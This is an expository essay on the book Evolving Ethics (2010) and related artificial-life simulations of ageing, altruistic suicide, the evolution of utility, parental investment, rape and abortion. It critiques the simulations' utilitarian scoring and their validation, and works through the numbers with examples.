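# Evolving Ethics (2010) by Mascaro, Korb, Nicholson and Woodberry, and the use of simulation in machine ethics

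## What the book set out to do and how its simulations work

*Evolving Ethics* (2010) is a book about ethics and computer simulation by Steven Mascaro, Kevin Korb, Ann Nicholson and Owen Woodberry of Monash University in Australia. It belongs to artificial life, or ALife, a field in which researchers study lifelike processes such as evolution by simulating populations of simple individuals, called agents. Each agent eats, moves, breeds and dies, and acts on rules inherited from its parents. The four researchers let such populations evolve for many generations, recorded which behaviours spread, and worked out whether those behaviours left the population better or worse off. The behaviours they studied include suicide, rape and abortion. They also used the same kind of simulation to study a biological question, why organisms age.

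The book grew out of Mascaro's and Woodberry's postgraduate research at Monash. Mascaro worked on the ethical cases. With Korb and Nicholson, he simulated altruistic suicide in *Suicide as an evolutionary stable strategy* (2001), then mating, rape and abortion in *Parental Investment and Reproductive Strategies* (2002). Woodberry worked on evolutionary theory, for which Monash awarded him a doctorate in 2014. Korb, his principal supervisor, received a doctorate in philosophy of science from Indiana University in 1992. A biographical note at Air Power Australia lists among Korb's interests Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain relations between variables as a graph of probabilities, evolutionary artificial life, and the epistemology of simulation, which concerns what people can learn by running one.

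Rob Stocker remarked in his review for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* that *Evolving Ethics* reads like the theses it is based on. The first four chapters introduce the science of ethics, evolutionary psychology, simulation as a form of experiment, and artificial life (ALife). The fifth reports experiments on evolution (ageing, suicide, parental investment), and the sixth reports experiments on ethics (rape and abortion). The final chapter discusses the prospects of the method.

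### Why simulate ethics

Philosophers have mostly done ethics by reasoning alone. In their 2001 report, Mascaro and colleagues said this was because social experimentation is not a viable option. No one may, for example, permit violence in one town and forbid it in another to see which fares better. Spronck and Berendsen wrote in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies* (2009) that experiments on ethics with people are themselves unethical. Evolution is also hard to study this way because, as Woodberry wrote in his thesis, *Evolutionary biology in silico* (2014), it works in nature over stretches of time and space that make controlled, repeatable experiments difficult.

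The authors took their evidence that a computer could help from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two prisoners held apart must each confess or stay silent. In the version in Lasquety-Reyes's *Computer Simulations of Ethics* (2023), a prisoner who confesses alone serves one year and the silent partner serves four. If both stay silent, they serve two years each, and if both confess, they serve three. Each prisoner serves a year less by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent. Axelrod invited people to submit strategies for a repeated version of the game and played them against one another by computer. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod (2000) later explained that even egoists have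 a reason to reciprocate because the players do not know when the game will end.

Axelrod had shown that a program could reveal facts about social behaviour that were hard to foresee. His tournaments had no landscape, food or death, and he did not judge the results by any ethical theory. Peter Danielson linked a similar tournament to an ethical theory in 1992, but according to Lasquety-Reyes, the Monash group were the first to simulate an ethical theory with an agent-based model, a program in which many individuals interact with one another and with a shared environment.

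### The simulated world

Stocker lists the components of the simulations as a space, a clock, a food supply, and agents that each have a life span, a level of health, a utility and a repertoire of behaviour. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for an agent. Health is a single number that represents both the agent's physical and psychological condition.

A closely related model shows how parts like these fit together. Spronck and Berendsen, at Tilburg University, based theirs partly on Mascaro's earlier work and published its settings in detail; the numbers that follow are theirs and not the book's. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, which starts with 200 agents and runs for 20,000 rounds. In each round the program picks the agents in random order, and each one goes through the same steps:

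1. The agent loses 10 units of health and ages by one round. It dies if its health reaches zero, or at the age of 100 rounds.
2. It looks for a mate within three cells. Both partners must be at least 18 rounds old and have at least 50 units of health. Each gives a quarter of its health to the child, and their turn is over.
3. If it cannot mate, it tries its inherited rules. A rule joins one or more tests to an action: if the nearest agent is younger than 10 and my own health is below 20, steal.
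4. If no rule applies, it forages, collecting up to 20 units of food from a cell.

A child is equally likely to inherit each part of each rule from either parent. It also has a 2% chance of a mutation, which alters a rule at random. The simulation needs no separate selection mechanism because food is scarce. About 6% of the 900 cells receive new food each round. If each of those cells holds 20 units, about 1,080 units appear each round, enough to sustain about 108 agents. Agents whose rules keep them fed survive to breed, and their rules become common.

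The Monash authors used the same principle with somewhat more complex components. Stocker mentions production rules (the if-then form above), decision trees (sequences of tests that lead to an action), and "meta-mutation" (mutation of the mutation rate itself). The experimenter decides which actions are possible, and evolution determines how often and in what circumstances agents perform them.

### What it takes for a behaviour to evolve

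A behaviour can turn up in a simulation by accident and vanish again, so the authors needed a stricter test. They took it from evolutionary game theory. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a behaviour that, once common in a population, rare alternatives cannot displace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, John Maynard Smith defined the concept in 1972, and a 1973 paper he wrote with George Price brought it into wide circulation. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to an individual playing A against one playing B. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

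- E(S, S) > E(T, S), so that the newcomer does worse against the majority than the majority does against itself; or
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), so that the newcomer does equally well against the majority but worse against its own kind.

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, confessing meets the first condition because a rare silent prisoner among confessors serves four years while the rest serve three. Tit for Tat, though successful, fails both conditions in the repeated game, because an agent that always cooperates does just as well among Tit for Tat players and nothing drives it out. Stability therefore has little to do with how good a behaviour is, since a population can be stuck with one that makes every member worse off.

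Self-sacrifice is hard to explain by evolution, because an agent that dies for others leaves fewer offspring. Biologists have two main explanations for how it could spread. In kin selection, a trait spreads because it helps relatives who carry the same genes. W. D. Hamilton gave the condition in 1964 as rb > c, where r is the degree of relatedness, b is the number of offspring the relative gains and c is the number the altruist loses. Full siblings have an r of one half, so the trait can spread if the altruist loses one offspring and a sibling gains more than two. In group selection, a trait spreads because groups that have it outlast or outgrow groups that lack it, even though selfish members do better within each group.

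Biologists have long argued over how much group selection can explain. Woodberry argued in his thesis that both mechanisms depend on inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure, which adds an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction to its own reproduction. A group benefit helps an altruistic gene only if the beneficiaries tend to carry that gene. Two of the book's most surprising claims, that ageing can be adaptive and that suicide can be an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), require some such way for a gene to benefit from harm to the individual.

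### How the authors judge an act

Whether the population is better off is a separate measurement. The authors adopt act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if it yields at least as much total utility as any alternative. They run a batch of simulations with the act enabled and an equal number with it disabled, perhaps under varying environmental conditions, and compare the utility in the two batches. Written out, the quantity of interest is

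difference = average total utility with the act − average total utility without it.

Averaging over a batch matters because two runs with identical settings will still diverge by chance, through where food lands and which mutations arise.

An invented example, which is not in the book, shows how the two measurements can disagree. Suppose that agents may hoard, taking food they do not need and keeping it from their neighbours. In ten runs with hoarding disabled, the world ends up supporting 100 agents with an average utility of 50, a total of 5,000. In ten runs with hoarding enabled, the share of agents that hoard climbs from 2% to 90% and stays there, and the world supports 70 agents with an average utility of 60, a total of 4,200. Hoarding evolves, but it is wrong by this test because it lowers total utility by 800. An experimenter who compared averages instead of totals would approve of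 hoarding, because average utility rises from 50 to 60.

This may not be act utilitarianism, which concerns particular acts. The authors considered a more literal way to apply the theory, which was to stop the program at the moment of one suicide, fork it into two copies, let the suicide happen in only one, and compare what follows. They rejected this because it was impractical and because kinds of act interested them more than single acts. Lasquety-Reyes objects that forking would have been more faithful to the theory, and that switching a whole kind of act on or off comes close to rule utilitarianism, which assesses rules by their general consequences. He seems right, since suicide could raise total utility across a batch even if some of the suicides lowered it. Comparing runs with and without a behaviour measures the effect of making it available to a population, including the effect on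 what evolves later. That is worth knowing, though it is closer to a question about policy than to one about how an individual should act.

### "Is" and "ought"

Anyone who brings evolution into ethics faces the charge of deriving an "ought" from an "is". The editors of the Principia Cybernetica Web blame this "naturalistic fallacy", the belief that human values can be deduced from natural evolution, for the bad name of evolutionary ethics. Mascaro and his co-authors answer the simple form of this charge by measuring whether a behaviour evolves separately from whether it is good. They do not infer that a behaviour is good because it evolved, and their method can show that a behaviour evolves and is bad, as in the hoarding case. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, the evolutionary half of their work is descriptive. The prescriptive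 half rests on utilitarianism, a moral premise they bring to the simulation from outside.

So the "ought" comes from the utilitarian premise, which the simulation cannot support. A reader who rejects utilitarianism can accept all the book's results without accepting any of its moral verdicts. Values also enter less visibly, because the programmer has to set the utility of each event, such as the harm of a rape. The authors say they set these figures "to reflect the real world to some approximation".

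A further complication is that the simulations tie utility to health. Lasquety-Reyes points out that the experimenter can distinguish a loss of utility from a loss of health but the agent cannot, since both change the same number. That number also governs survival, so an act that lowers an agent's utility also lowers its chances of breeding. Utility and reproductive success are therefore not independent in practice, though they are different in principle.

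### Why act utilitarianism

The authors chose act utilitarianism for two reasons. They think it is right, and they think it is "the only ethical system which allows us to measure the outcomes" of a simulation and rank them. In their view, duties and virtues depend on the exact meaning of words such as "honest" or "promise", so a program could not apply them until someone had solved natural language understanding. They applied this objection even to rule utilitarianism.

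Lasquety-Reyes strongly disagrees and suggests how to simulate each rival theory. Rule utilitarianism needs no new program, because the experimenter can take the existing on and off runs and add up utility over the whole timeline instead of over one period, such as a drought. For Kant's ethics, in which one may act only on a principle one could will as a universal law, he proposes a simulation within a simulation. Before acting, the agent runs a model of its own world in which everybody does the same, and refrains if that world collapses or becomes badly unequal. A simulation of care ethics, which starts from concrete relationships, could begin with a lasting link between parent and child, so that a parent takes greater risks for food as the child's health falls. A virtue can be represented as a probability, so a just agent might decline 70% of its chances to cheat and become a little more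 just each time it declines.

He had already built part of this. In *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics* (2019) he presented a working program for temperance, the virtue that moderates physical desires, in which the agents have physical, cognitive, emotional and social components. Kremer-Herman (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, has since compared a range of socio-ethical models within one simulation framework. Natural language was therefore never as great a barrier as the authors thought, and language models have now removed much of it.

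Their other claim, about measuring outcomes, is stronger. Building agents that follow a theory is a different task from scoring a whole population by that theory. Lasquety-Reyes's Kantian agent has to decide whether the world it imagines is a good one, and he concedes that if the test were benefit to everyone, the result would resemble utilitarianism. He instead requires the world to be "sustainable and balanced", with wealth limits that the programmer picks. A temperate agent has a temperance score, but the experimenter cannot tell from that score whether one society is better than another. Utilitarianism includes a ranking of outcomes, whereas the other theories need further assumptions to produce one, which their own defenders might not accept.

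### Validation

This leaves open whether the simulated world resembles the real one in the respects that matter. Modellers use the term "validation" for showing that it does. A program can run exactly as intended and still be no guide to human beings. The risk is greatest when the conclusion is about something as complicated as abortion and the agents consist of a few rules and a health score.

The philosopher of science Beckett Sterner raised a version of this objection in his review, *Agent-based computer simulation and ethics* (2012). He complained that, except in its discussions of group selection, the book does not acknowledge or analyse the extensive empirical evidence on ageing, rape, suicide and abortion "as topics in themselves". This is a serious complaint about a book whose authors announce "a new experimental science", because without that evidence readers have no independent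 check on its assumptions. Some of those assumptions are contentious. Stocker reports that the rape experiments assume one of two controversial theories of why rape occurs, but he was much less troubled than Sterner. He found the experimental chapters demanding but judged that "the science is strong", and he credited the authors with acknowledging their limitations.

Sterner also noted an approach to validation that the authors do not mention. A modeller who only wants to predict an outcome can test how reliable the predictions are without checking whether the program's structure matches the real process. This would suit the evolutionary half of the project, where researchers could check whether a behaviour really becomes more common when food runs short. It would be of little use for the ethical half, because no field study can record a population's total utility under two alternative histories.

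How much validation the book needs depends on what its simulations are for, and philosophers disagree about what simulations are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes decades of debate over whether they are an extension of modelling or more like experiments. In a 2019 article, Lasquety-Reyes suggested more modestly that a simulation could be a more complex and precise counterpart to the thought experiments philosophers already use. On that view, running a simulation shows what follows from a set of assumptions, which is useful even when the assumptions are false, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a finding about people. Mascaro and colleagues wanted more than this when they called their method empirical.

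They answered the charge that their simulations are too simple or naive with "go forth and simulate better!" This is a reasonable reply to that charge, since a critic who thinks an omitted factor would change the result can add it and run the program again, which is not possible with most arguments in ethics. But it does not answer Sterner's complaint, because a more detailed simulation has more numbers to set, and without evidence for their values, the added detail does not make it more realistic. Korb later took up the problem directly, with Nicholas Geard and Alan Dorin, in *A Bayesian Approach to the Validation of Agent-Based Models* (2013).

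## Experiments on ageing, altruistic suicide and the evolution of utility

The ageing experiments are the easiest of the Monash group's experiments for outsiders to judge, because biologists have studied ageing since the nineteenth century and have a rival explanation for it. Ageing raises no ethical question in itself, but the experiments on ageing and suicide share the idea that a group can gain when its members die.

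### Ageing

Ageing makes an organism weaker, less fertile and more likely to die, yet natural selection has not removed the genes that cause it. The standard explanation is that selection is too weak late in life to do so. Accidents, predators and disease kill many animals before they grow old, and the survivors have usually had most of their offspring by then. A mutation that is harmful only in old age therefore has little effect on how many descendants an animal leaves. Peter Medawar argued in the 1950s that such mutations accumulate over the generations. George Williams added in 1957 that some genes that are harmful in old age spread because they are useful in youth. Both accounts treat ageing as a by-product that benefits no one.

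August Weismann proposed in 1882 that natural selection had produced a death mechanism to clear away the worn-out members of a population, as Roget, Macmurray and colleagues recount in *A scenario for an evolutionary selection of ageing*. Most biologists abandoned this idea, and Weismann later moved away from it. *The Evolution of Aging* (2005) was the first of several studies of the question by Woodberry, Korb and Nicholson. In *A Simulation Study of the Evolution of Aging* (2006), they proposed that ageing is adaptive after all, because it keeps a group genetically diverse.

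The proposal depends on diseases that evolve alongside their hosts. Such a disease tends to adapt to whichever type of host is most common. If hosts live a long time, the group's mix of genes changes slowly and the disease has time to specialise. If they die sooner, young hosts with new combinations of genes replace them, and a disease that can infect some hosts is less likely to infect them all. A group whose members age may therefore survive an epidemic that would wipe out a group whose members do not.

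To test this, the researchers built a world of competing groups in which both the hosts and their diseases evolve. According to Stocker, the book reports four such experiments, on the effects of genetic ageing, accidental death and disease. Accidental death matters because it allows new hosts to replace old ones without ageing. It also leaves fewer old hosts for selection to act on, which is the condition under which ageing would evolve as a by-product. Disease matters because without it diversity would not protect the group, and ageing would have only disadvantages.

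The groups with shorter life spans were more diverse. In *A simulation study of the evolution of ageing*, Woodberry, Korb and Nicholson (2007) reported that ageing evolved adaptively in some circumstances and non-adaptively in others. The experiments showed that ageing can evolve for the benefit of the group when diversity is valuable enough. They did not refute Medawar and Williams, whose explanation may hold in only some simulated worlds.

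The main difficulty is the free rider. Suppose a host in an ageing group carries a mutation that stops it from ageing. Its neighbours' diversity still protects it, and because it goes on breeding after they have died, it leaves more offspring than they do. Its descendants should therefore take over the group. Sexual reproduction makes the problem worse, since the host's offspring can inherit useful new genes from mates that do age. Woodberry and his colleagues answered that group selection here rests on kin selection. This answer is coherent, but it limits the claim to species that live in groups of relatives and admit few outsiders.

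*Species Selection of Aging for the Sake of Diversity* (2008), by the same three researchers, extended the argument from groups to whole species. Selection can act on species only if they stay distinct and stable for long enough to compete. In his thesis, Woodberry connected this requirement with punctuated equilibrium, the pattern in the fossil record in which species change little for long periods and then change quickly. Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had claimed in 1972 that this pattern provides a basis for selection among species, and Woodberry's simulations supported their claim.

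Roget and colleagues reopened the question more recently with a different model. Its organisms reproduce asexually and have two genes, one for the age at which fertility ends and one for the age at which the risk of death begins. Whatever the starting values, the organisms evolved so that the risk of death began before fertility ended. The researchers then had two populations with equal initial growth rates compete. In one, parents past the onset of ageing had offspring that were at risk of death from birth. This is an extreme version of the Lansing effect, seen in several species, in which the offspring of old parents have shorter lives.

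Under moderate competition, and with mutation switched on, the population with this handicap collapsed only 56% to 66% as often as the other and produced about three times as many individuals. With mutation switched off, the two collapsed almost equally often. This supports the researchers' explanation that ageing populations try out new genetic variants faster. The mechanism differs from protection against disease, but in both models a population gains from ageing because its genes change more quickly. Since these organisms do not mate, however, the model leaves out the problem of non-ageing individuals that acquire good genes from ageing ones.

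Evidence from real animals does not yet decide between the two views. Roget and colleagues note that the same kinds of genes influence life span in worms, flies, mice and humans, so selection has something to act on. But those genes also regulate growth, as Williams would have expected of genes that help the young and harm the old. The Monash hypothesis would gain more support if, among related species, those that live in close family groups and suffer heavily from disease turned out to age faster.

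### Altruistic suicide

Ageing is inherited and kills an agent slowly, whereas suicide is an action that an agent may or may not take, depending on its circumstances. *Suicide as an evolutionarily stable strategy* (2001), which Mascaro, Korb and Nicholson presented at a conference on artificial life in Prague, deals with altruistic suicide, where one agent's death helps others to survive. When food is limited, the most obvious way a death helps is by leaving the others the food that the dead agent would have eaten.

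Hamilton's rule, rb > c, shows when such a sacrifice could spread. An agent close to starving might expect only 0.1 further offspring, so its death favours its genes if its siblings have more than 0.2 additional offspring between them as a result. For a healthy agent that expects three more offspring, the siblings would need to have more than six additional offspring. Hunger is therefore the natural trigger for the sacrifice, since a rule such as "die when starving" can spread where an unconditional rule to die could not.

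Mascaro and his colleagues reported, based on simulation runs, that suicide can be an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). In such a test, mutation keeps producing agents that would not kill themselves, and suicide counts as stable if these agents fail to take over. This is weaker than a proof, because an ESS by definition resists every alternative, and a simulation tests only those that its rules allow and that mutation happens to produce. The result also does not establish how common the right conditions are.

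Evolving Ethics separately tests whether suicide makes the population better off, by comparing runs with and without it. Lasquety-Reyes reports that suicide came out as ethical only in extreme cases when food was scarce, such as a drought. An invented example shows why scarcity matters. Ten agents have 20 units of health each and need 10 units of food per round, but only 60 units arrive. If they share the food equally, each loses 4 units of health per round, and all ten are dead after five rounds. If four die at the start, the other six get 10 units each and survive for as long as the supply lasts. If 100 units arrive, there is enough for everyone, and each suicide only removes a healthy agent.

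The example slightly overstates the benefit of suicide, because agents in a real run would not weaken at exactly the same rate. Some would starve before others and leave food for the rest, so starvation would thin the population without any altruism. The advantage of suicide is that an agent that is going to die anyway stops eating sooner. This may be why the benefit appeared only in extreme conditions. Scarcity also lowers the cost in Hamilton's rule, so the conditions that help suicide to evolve are much the same as those that make it useful, which was not the case for hoarding.

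None of this applies directly to human suicide, because survivors grieve and lose the help the dead person would have given, and a model would have to count both.

Biologists have tested the evolutionary half of the idea on other species, with mixed results. David Gems of University College London explained in *Some worms programmed to die early for sake of colony* (2020) why, in theory, altruistic death to leave food for relatives normally cannot evolve. Longer-lived individuals eat the food and outcompete the altruists' family. He makes an exception for colonies of close relatives, where there are few unrelated neighbours to take the benefit. Galimov and Gems (2020), in *Shorter life and reduced fecundity can increase colony fitness*, simulated such colonies of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and found that an earlier death could help the colony by reducing its demand for food.

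*Adaptive suicide*, by Humphreys and Ruxton, reviews the evidence for a related idea, that an animal with a fatal parasite might kill itself to protect its kin. The original hypothesis set three conditions. The host must have no prospect of reproducing, the parasites that emerge from it must be more likely to infect its kin than other animals, and its kin must reproduce more as a result of its death. Researchers have found this hard to demonstrate even among social and clonal insects, where relatedness is high.

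Evidence of altruistic suicide can be ambiguous, as it is in pea aphids. If a wasp parasitises an aphid early in its development, the aphid will have no offspring, and it makes a dangerous escape by dropping off the plant when a predator approaches. An aphid attacked later can still have seven or eight offspring, and it behaves normally. This fits Hamilton's rule, since only the aphids with no future offspring to lose take the risk. But they drop only when a predator is near. If their deaths protected their relatives, they could stay and let the predator eat them along with the parasite, so dropping may instead save the parasite.

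Infected bumblebees that leave their nest resemble the Monash case more closely. One explanation is that a sick bee's departure saves the colony food. Humphreys and Ruxton call this the "Captain Oates Effect", after the Antarctic explorer who walked out of his tent to his death. Critics replied that infected bees can still feed themselves from flowers, so their absence may save the colony very little. Humphreys and Ruxton found the most persuasive evidence in bacteria. Some bacterial cells destroy themselves when a virus infects them, which stops the virus from spreading to neighbours that are often their clones.

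Saving food also turned out to be the wrong explanation for why every male in some marsupial species dies after the mating season, before his offspring are born. *Sperm competition drives the evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals* attributes these deaths to sexual selection on individual males, who put so much into competing to father offspring that their immune systems collapse. Biologists had often explained the deaths as a sacrifice that left more food for the young. A simulation that contains only this altruistic explanation could reproduce the deaths even though the explanation is wrong.

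### The evolution of utility

In the suicide experiments, the programmers chose to tie what was good or bad for an agent to its health. That choice would look less arbitrary if creatures tended to evolve a liking for whatever helps them reproduce. The book discussed this possibility only briefly, but Korb and Brumley (2015) examined it further in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* Their title comes from a book by Jared Diamond, who assumed that sex is fun because animals that did not enjoy it died out.

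The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels disagree. They argued in 2006 that an animal with perfect foresight would need no feelings about its actions, because it could work out which action would leave the most offspring and take it. In their view, feelings are useful only to correct mistakes in prediction. An animal that underestimates how much an action helps it to reproduce needs to enjoy that action just enough to make up the difference. Korb and Brumley call this Gap Theory and largely accept it, but they reject the further conclusion that what animals enjoy is unrelated to what is good for their reproduction.

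The model has two actions, A and not-A, which lead to an offspring with probabilities p and q. The agent does not know these and relies on its estimates, p′ and q′. An offspring is worth 1, and the agent also gets a utility of y from doing A, whether or not an offspring results. Its expected value for A is therefore p′(1 + y) + (1 − p′)y, which simplifies to p′ + y. Its expected value for not-A is q′. So the agent follows the rule

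choose A if p′ − q′ + y > 0.

The best choice is A whenever p − q > 0. The agent's rule matches this exactly if y = (p − q) − (p′ − q′), which is the true difference between the actions minus the estimated difference.

The formula allows y to be related to fitness, as an example can show without any simulation. Suppose animals are cautious and underestimate all differences. If an action's true advantage is 0.10 but seems to be 0.06, the animal needs a utility of +0.04 to correct the error. If a true disadvantage of 0.10 seems to be 0.06, the correction is −0.04. The animal then enjoys what is good for its reproduction and dislikes what is bad for it. The economists' conclusion follows only if prediction errors are random, and Korb and Brumley point out that psychologists have found many systematic ones.

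Korb and Brumley also built a simulation, which starts with 40 agents on a grid of 41 by 41 cells whose opposite edges join. Each agent inherits its utility for A and its two estimates. When its action succeeds, it produces a slightly mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, if that cell is empty. Korb and Brumley ran each setting 30 times for 501 steps, and replaced any run in which the population died out. In the first experiment, they held the estimates fixed, let utility evolve, and measured the correlation between an agent's utility for A and its number of offspring.

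| True chances (p, q) | Estimates (p′, q′) | y needed to close the gap | Mean correlation, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.20 | 0.16, 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.0125 ± 0.0063 |
| 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | −0.000232 ± 0.00665 |
| 0.20, 0.15 | 0.19, 0.14 | 0 | 0.01195 ± 0.0074 |

In the top row the true difference is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 and the agent's estimate is 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, so the utility that closes the gap is −0.01. Korb and Brumley attribute the negative correlation to these agents overestimating A, and the positive one in the bottom row to agents underestimating A, at 0.19 instead of 0.20. But the agents in the bottom row underestimate not-A by the same amount, so the true and estimated differences are both 0.05 and there is no gap to close. The row may contain a misprint, because a q′ of 0.15 would make it a mirror image of the top one.

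A simpler explanation fits all three rows. Agents with a high utility for A are more likely to choose it, so they will have fewer offspring when A is the worse action, as in the top row, and more when it is the better one, as in the bottom row. The sign of the correlation would then depend on which action is better, not on the error in prediction. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making A the better action and having the agents overestimate it.

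The correlations are also tiny. Even the largest accounts for less than 0.02 per cent of the variation in offspring, although two of the three differ reliably from zero. Korb and Brumley found that the correlations peaked early and then declined as the population became genetically more uniform. Their results show that utility and reproduction can be related in this model, which is enough to rebut a claim that the two are never related, but they are not evidence of a strong relation.

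The second experiment tested an idea that had first appeared in *Evolving Ethics*, that feelings evolved before the ability to predict. Feelings are quick and need no memory, so simple animals could have had them first, and those that enjoyed harmful actions would have died out. Prediction would then have evolved in animals that already liked the right things. Korb and Brumley acknowledge that this is speculative. They varied the step at which utility and prediction began to evolve, and measured the average utility for A at the end. These are the results for agents that began by underestimating A:

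| | Prediction evolves from the start | Prediction evolves from step 150 | Prediction never evolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility evolves from the start** | 0.630 | 0.838 | 0.876 |
| **Utility evolves from step 150** | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.705 |

Utility reached 0.838 when it had a head start of 150 steps, but only 0.402 when prediction had the head start. Part of that difference arises because utility has fewer steps in which to grow when it starts evolving later. But the order also matters, since within each row utility has the same number of steps and still ends up higher the later prediction begins. The same pattern appeared when the agents began with accurate estimates or overestimated A.

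The size of these utilities is harder to reconcile with Gap Theory. When the agents' estimates were accurate and never changed, there was no gap, so the utility should have been zero, but it averaged 0.737. When the agents overestimated A throughout, the utility should have been negative, but it averaged 0.721. The decision rule may explain this. Once an agent's utility for A is high enough for it to choose A, a higher utility doesn't change its behaviour, so selection removes agents whose utility is too low but has no effect on those whose utility is too high.

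## Experiments on rape and abortion

The book's other two ethical cases, rape and abortion, concern reproduction. The Monash researchers approached them through parental investment theory, which explains behavioral differences between the sexes by how much each invests in its young.

### Parental investment

The biologist Robert Trivers set out the theory in 1972 in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*. Parental investment is whatever a parent puts into one offspring, such as food, time or the effort of pregnancy, that reduces its ability to invest in others. Trivers argued that the sex that invests more will be choosier about mates, because it loses more from a bad choice, and that the other sex will compete for matings.

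In an invented example, ten females and ten males each have 3,000 units of energy to use in a lifetime, and a child takes 300 units from its mother and 30 from its father. Each female can have ten children, so the group can have 100. One male has enough energy to father all 100, but every child has only one father, so the males also average ten. If one of them fathers 40, the other nine share 60. Extra matings can therefore give a male many more children, but they give no more to a female who already has enough mates for her ten.

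The important factor in this theory is which parent invests in the young, and that varies between species. Females care for the young alone in about 90% of mammal species, while both parents care for them in about 90% of bird species. Among amphibians, care by the father alone has evolved about as often as care by the mother alone.

In their 2002 report, Mascaro, Korb and Nicholson simulated the effect of parental investment on consensual mating, rape and abortion. In a later chapter, *An ALife Investigation on the Origins of Dimorphic Parental Investments* (listed in the computer science bibliography dblp), they studied why one sex comes to invest more than the other.

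The conclusions we can draw from such a simulation depend on how much the programmer leaves to evolve. In *Mating Strategies in a Darwinian Microworld*, males and females at first differed only in that females were sometimes unavailable to mate, so any difference in choosiness that evolved would be a consequence of that. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) applies Trivers's theory to agents controlled by a language model, but fixes more of the outcome in advance. Eight "providers" can propose reproduction, using 6 food and 3 tokens, and eight "choosers" evaluate the proposals, using 12 food and 5 tokens. Because the rules assign these roles, the design cannot show that unequal investment produces them.

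### Rape as an inherited behaviour

Stocker describes two controversial hypotheses about why rape occurs. According to the direct adaptation hypothesis, a tendency to rape is heritable and spread because individuals who had it left more offspring. According to the by-product hypothesis, rape is a side effect of other traits, and selection never favoured rape itself. Those traits might include strong sexual desire and a readiness to use force.

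*Why Do Men Rape?* (McKibbin, Shackelford and colleagues, 2008) discusses evidence consistent with men having evolved psychological mechanisms that motivate rape in specific contexts, and argues for a more nuanced view of rapists' behaviour. The adaptation hypothesis has difficulty explaining why many victims are children, men, or women past childbearing age, since raping them cannot produce offspring. Neither hypothesis excuses rape.

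The Monash researchers assumed direct adaptation when they modified their program for these experiments, so the results cannot show which hypothesis is true. If rape becomes common in the simulation, that shows that an inherited tendency to rape could spread under the conditions the programmers chose, not that humans have inherited one. To compare the hypotheses, an experimenter could give agents heritable levels of aggression and sexual desire that also affect their other behaviour, then check whether rape appears in runs without a separate gene for it.

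The simulation could test whether unequal parental investment makes the sexes behave differently. Stocker explains that females invest more in their offspring, which leaves them less healthy and so less interested in consensual sex. As a result, males are more likely than females to rape. Mascaro and colleagues reported "clear support" for the view that differing parental investment after rape causes this difference between the sexes.

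A simulation suits a causal claim like this one because an experimenter can change what each sex invests and keep everything else the same. But in this simulation, investment has its effect through a specific link between health and willingness to mate, which the programmers built in. People refuse sex for many reasons unrelated to their physical condition. The empirical evidence that Sterner complained was missing would be especially useful here, to show whether anything like this link exists in people.

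### How far the chosen values decide the verdict

To judge rape by act utilitarianism, the researchers needed numbers for the harm it does. Lasquety-Reyes gives the values from the book:

| Outcome | Effect on the target | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rape | −70 utility | +5 utility |
| Prevented rape | −10 utility | −15 utility and −60 health |

The attacker's losses after a prevented rape represent punishment. The chance of prevention was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, depending on the experiment. If a completed rape led to a child, the victim also had to spend between 110 and 590 units of health on raising it.

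The researchers concluded that rape is always wrong. Lasquety-Reyes gives the reason as the unavoidable costs to the victim's health, both physical and psychological. Simple arithmetic, which is not taken from the book, shows how much of this verdict was already present in the table. Counting utility alone, a completed rape adds up to −70 + 5 = −65 and a prevented one to −10 − 15 = −25. If the chance of prevention is m, the average for an attempt is

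(1 − m) × (−65) + m × (−25) = −65 + 40m.

This is negative for every possible value of m. The next table gives the results for the three values used in the experiments, with and without the attacker's loss of health. The table leaves out the burden of raising a child.

| Chance of prevention | Utility per attempt | Utility and health per attempt | Attacker's share of the combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|
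| 0.5 | −45 | −75 | −35 |
| 0.75 | −35 | −80 | −55 |
| 0.9 | −29 | −83 | −67 |

Lasquety-Reyes asks why the harm of being raped should be 70 units rather than 100 or 150, and whether it should be the same in every case. These are reasonable questions, but the average effect of an attempt would be negative whatever the answers. Even if a completed rape did the victim no harm, an attempt would still average −10 units when the chance of prevention was 0.5, because prevented attempts also do harm. The only positive number the programmers entered was the attacker's gain of 5 units, which is too small to outweigh the harms.

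Only indirect effects on the population could have reversed the verdict. A child born of rape adds its own utility to the population's total. If there were food to spare, enough extra children could in principle outweigh the harm to the victims. When food is scarce, an extra child mostly takes the place of another, and the victim has fewer resources for children she would have chosen to have. The simulation was needed to find out whether such effects were large enough to outweigh the harm, and the verdict implies that they were not. This is a limited finding about the model. If the total had been positive, most people would have taken it as a reason to reject the utilitarian test or the model, not to approve of rape.

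The table is more informative about evolution than about ethics. Attackers lose health on average with each attempt, so a tendency to rape can spread only through the children it produces. When the chance of prevention is 0.5, half of attempts succeed, so the attacker loses 70 units for each completed rape. The loss rises to 220 units at 0.75 and 670 at 0.9. A mother loses at most 590 units on a child, less than the attacker's loss at 0.9, and not every rape produces a child. Rape should therefore spread much less easily when others usually prevent it. The size of this effect depends on how often males find willing partners, which is hard to work out without running the program.

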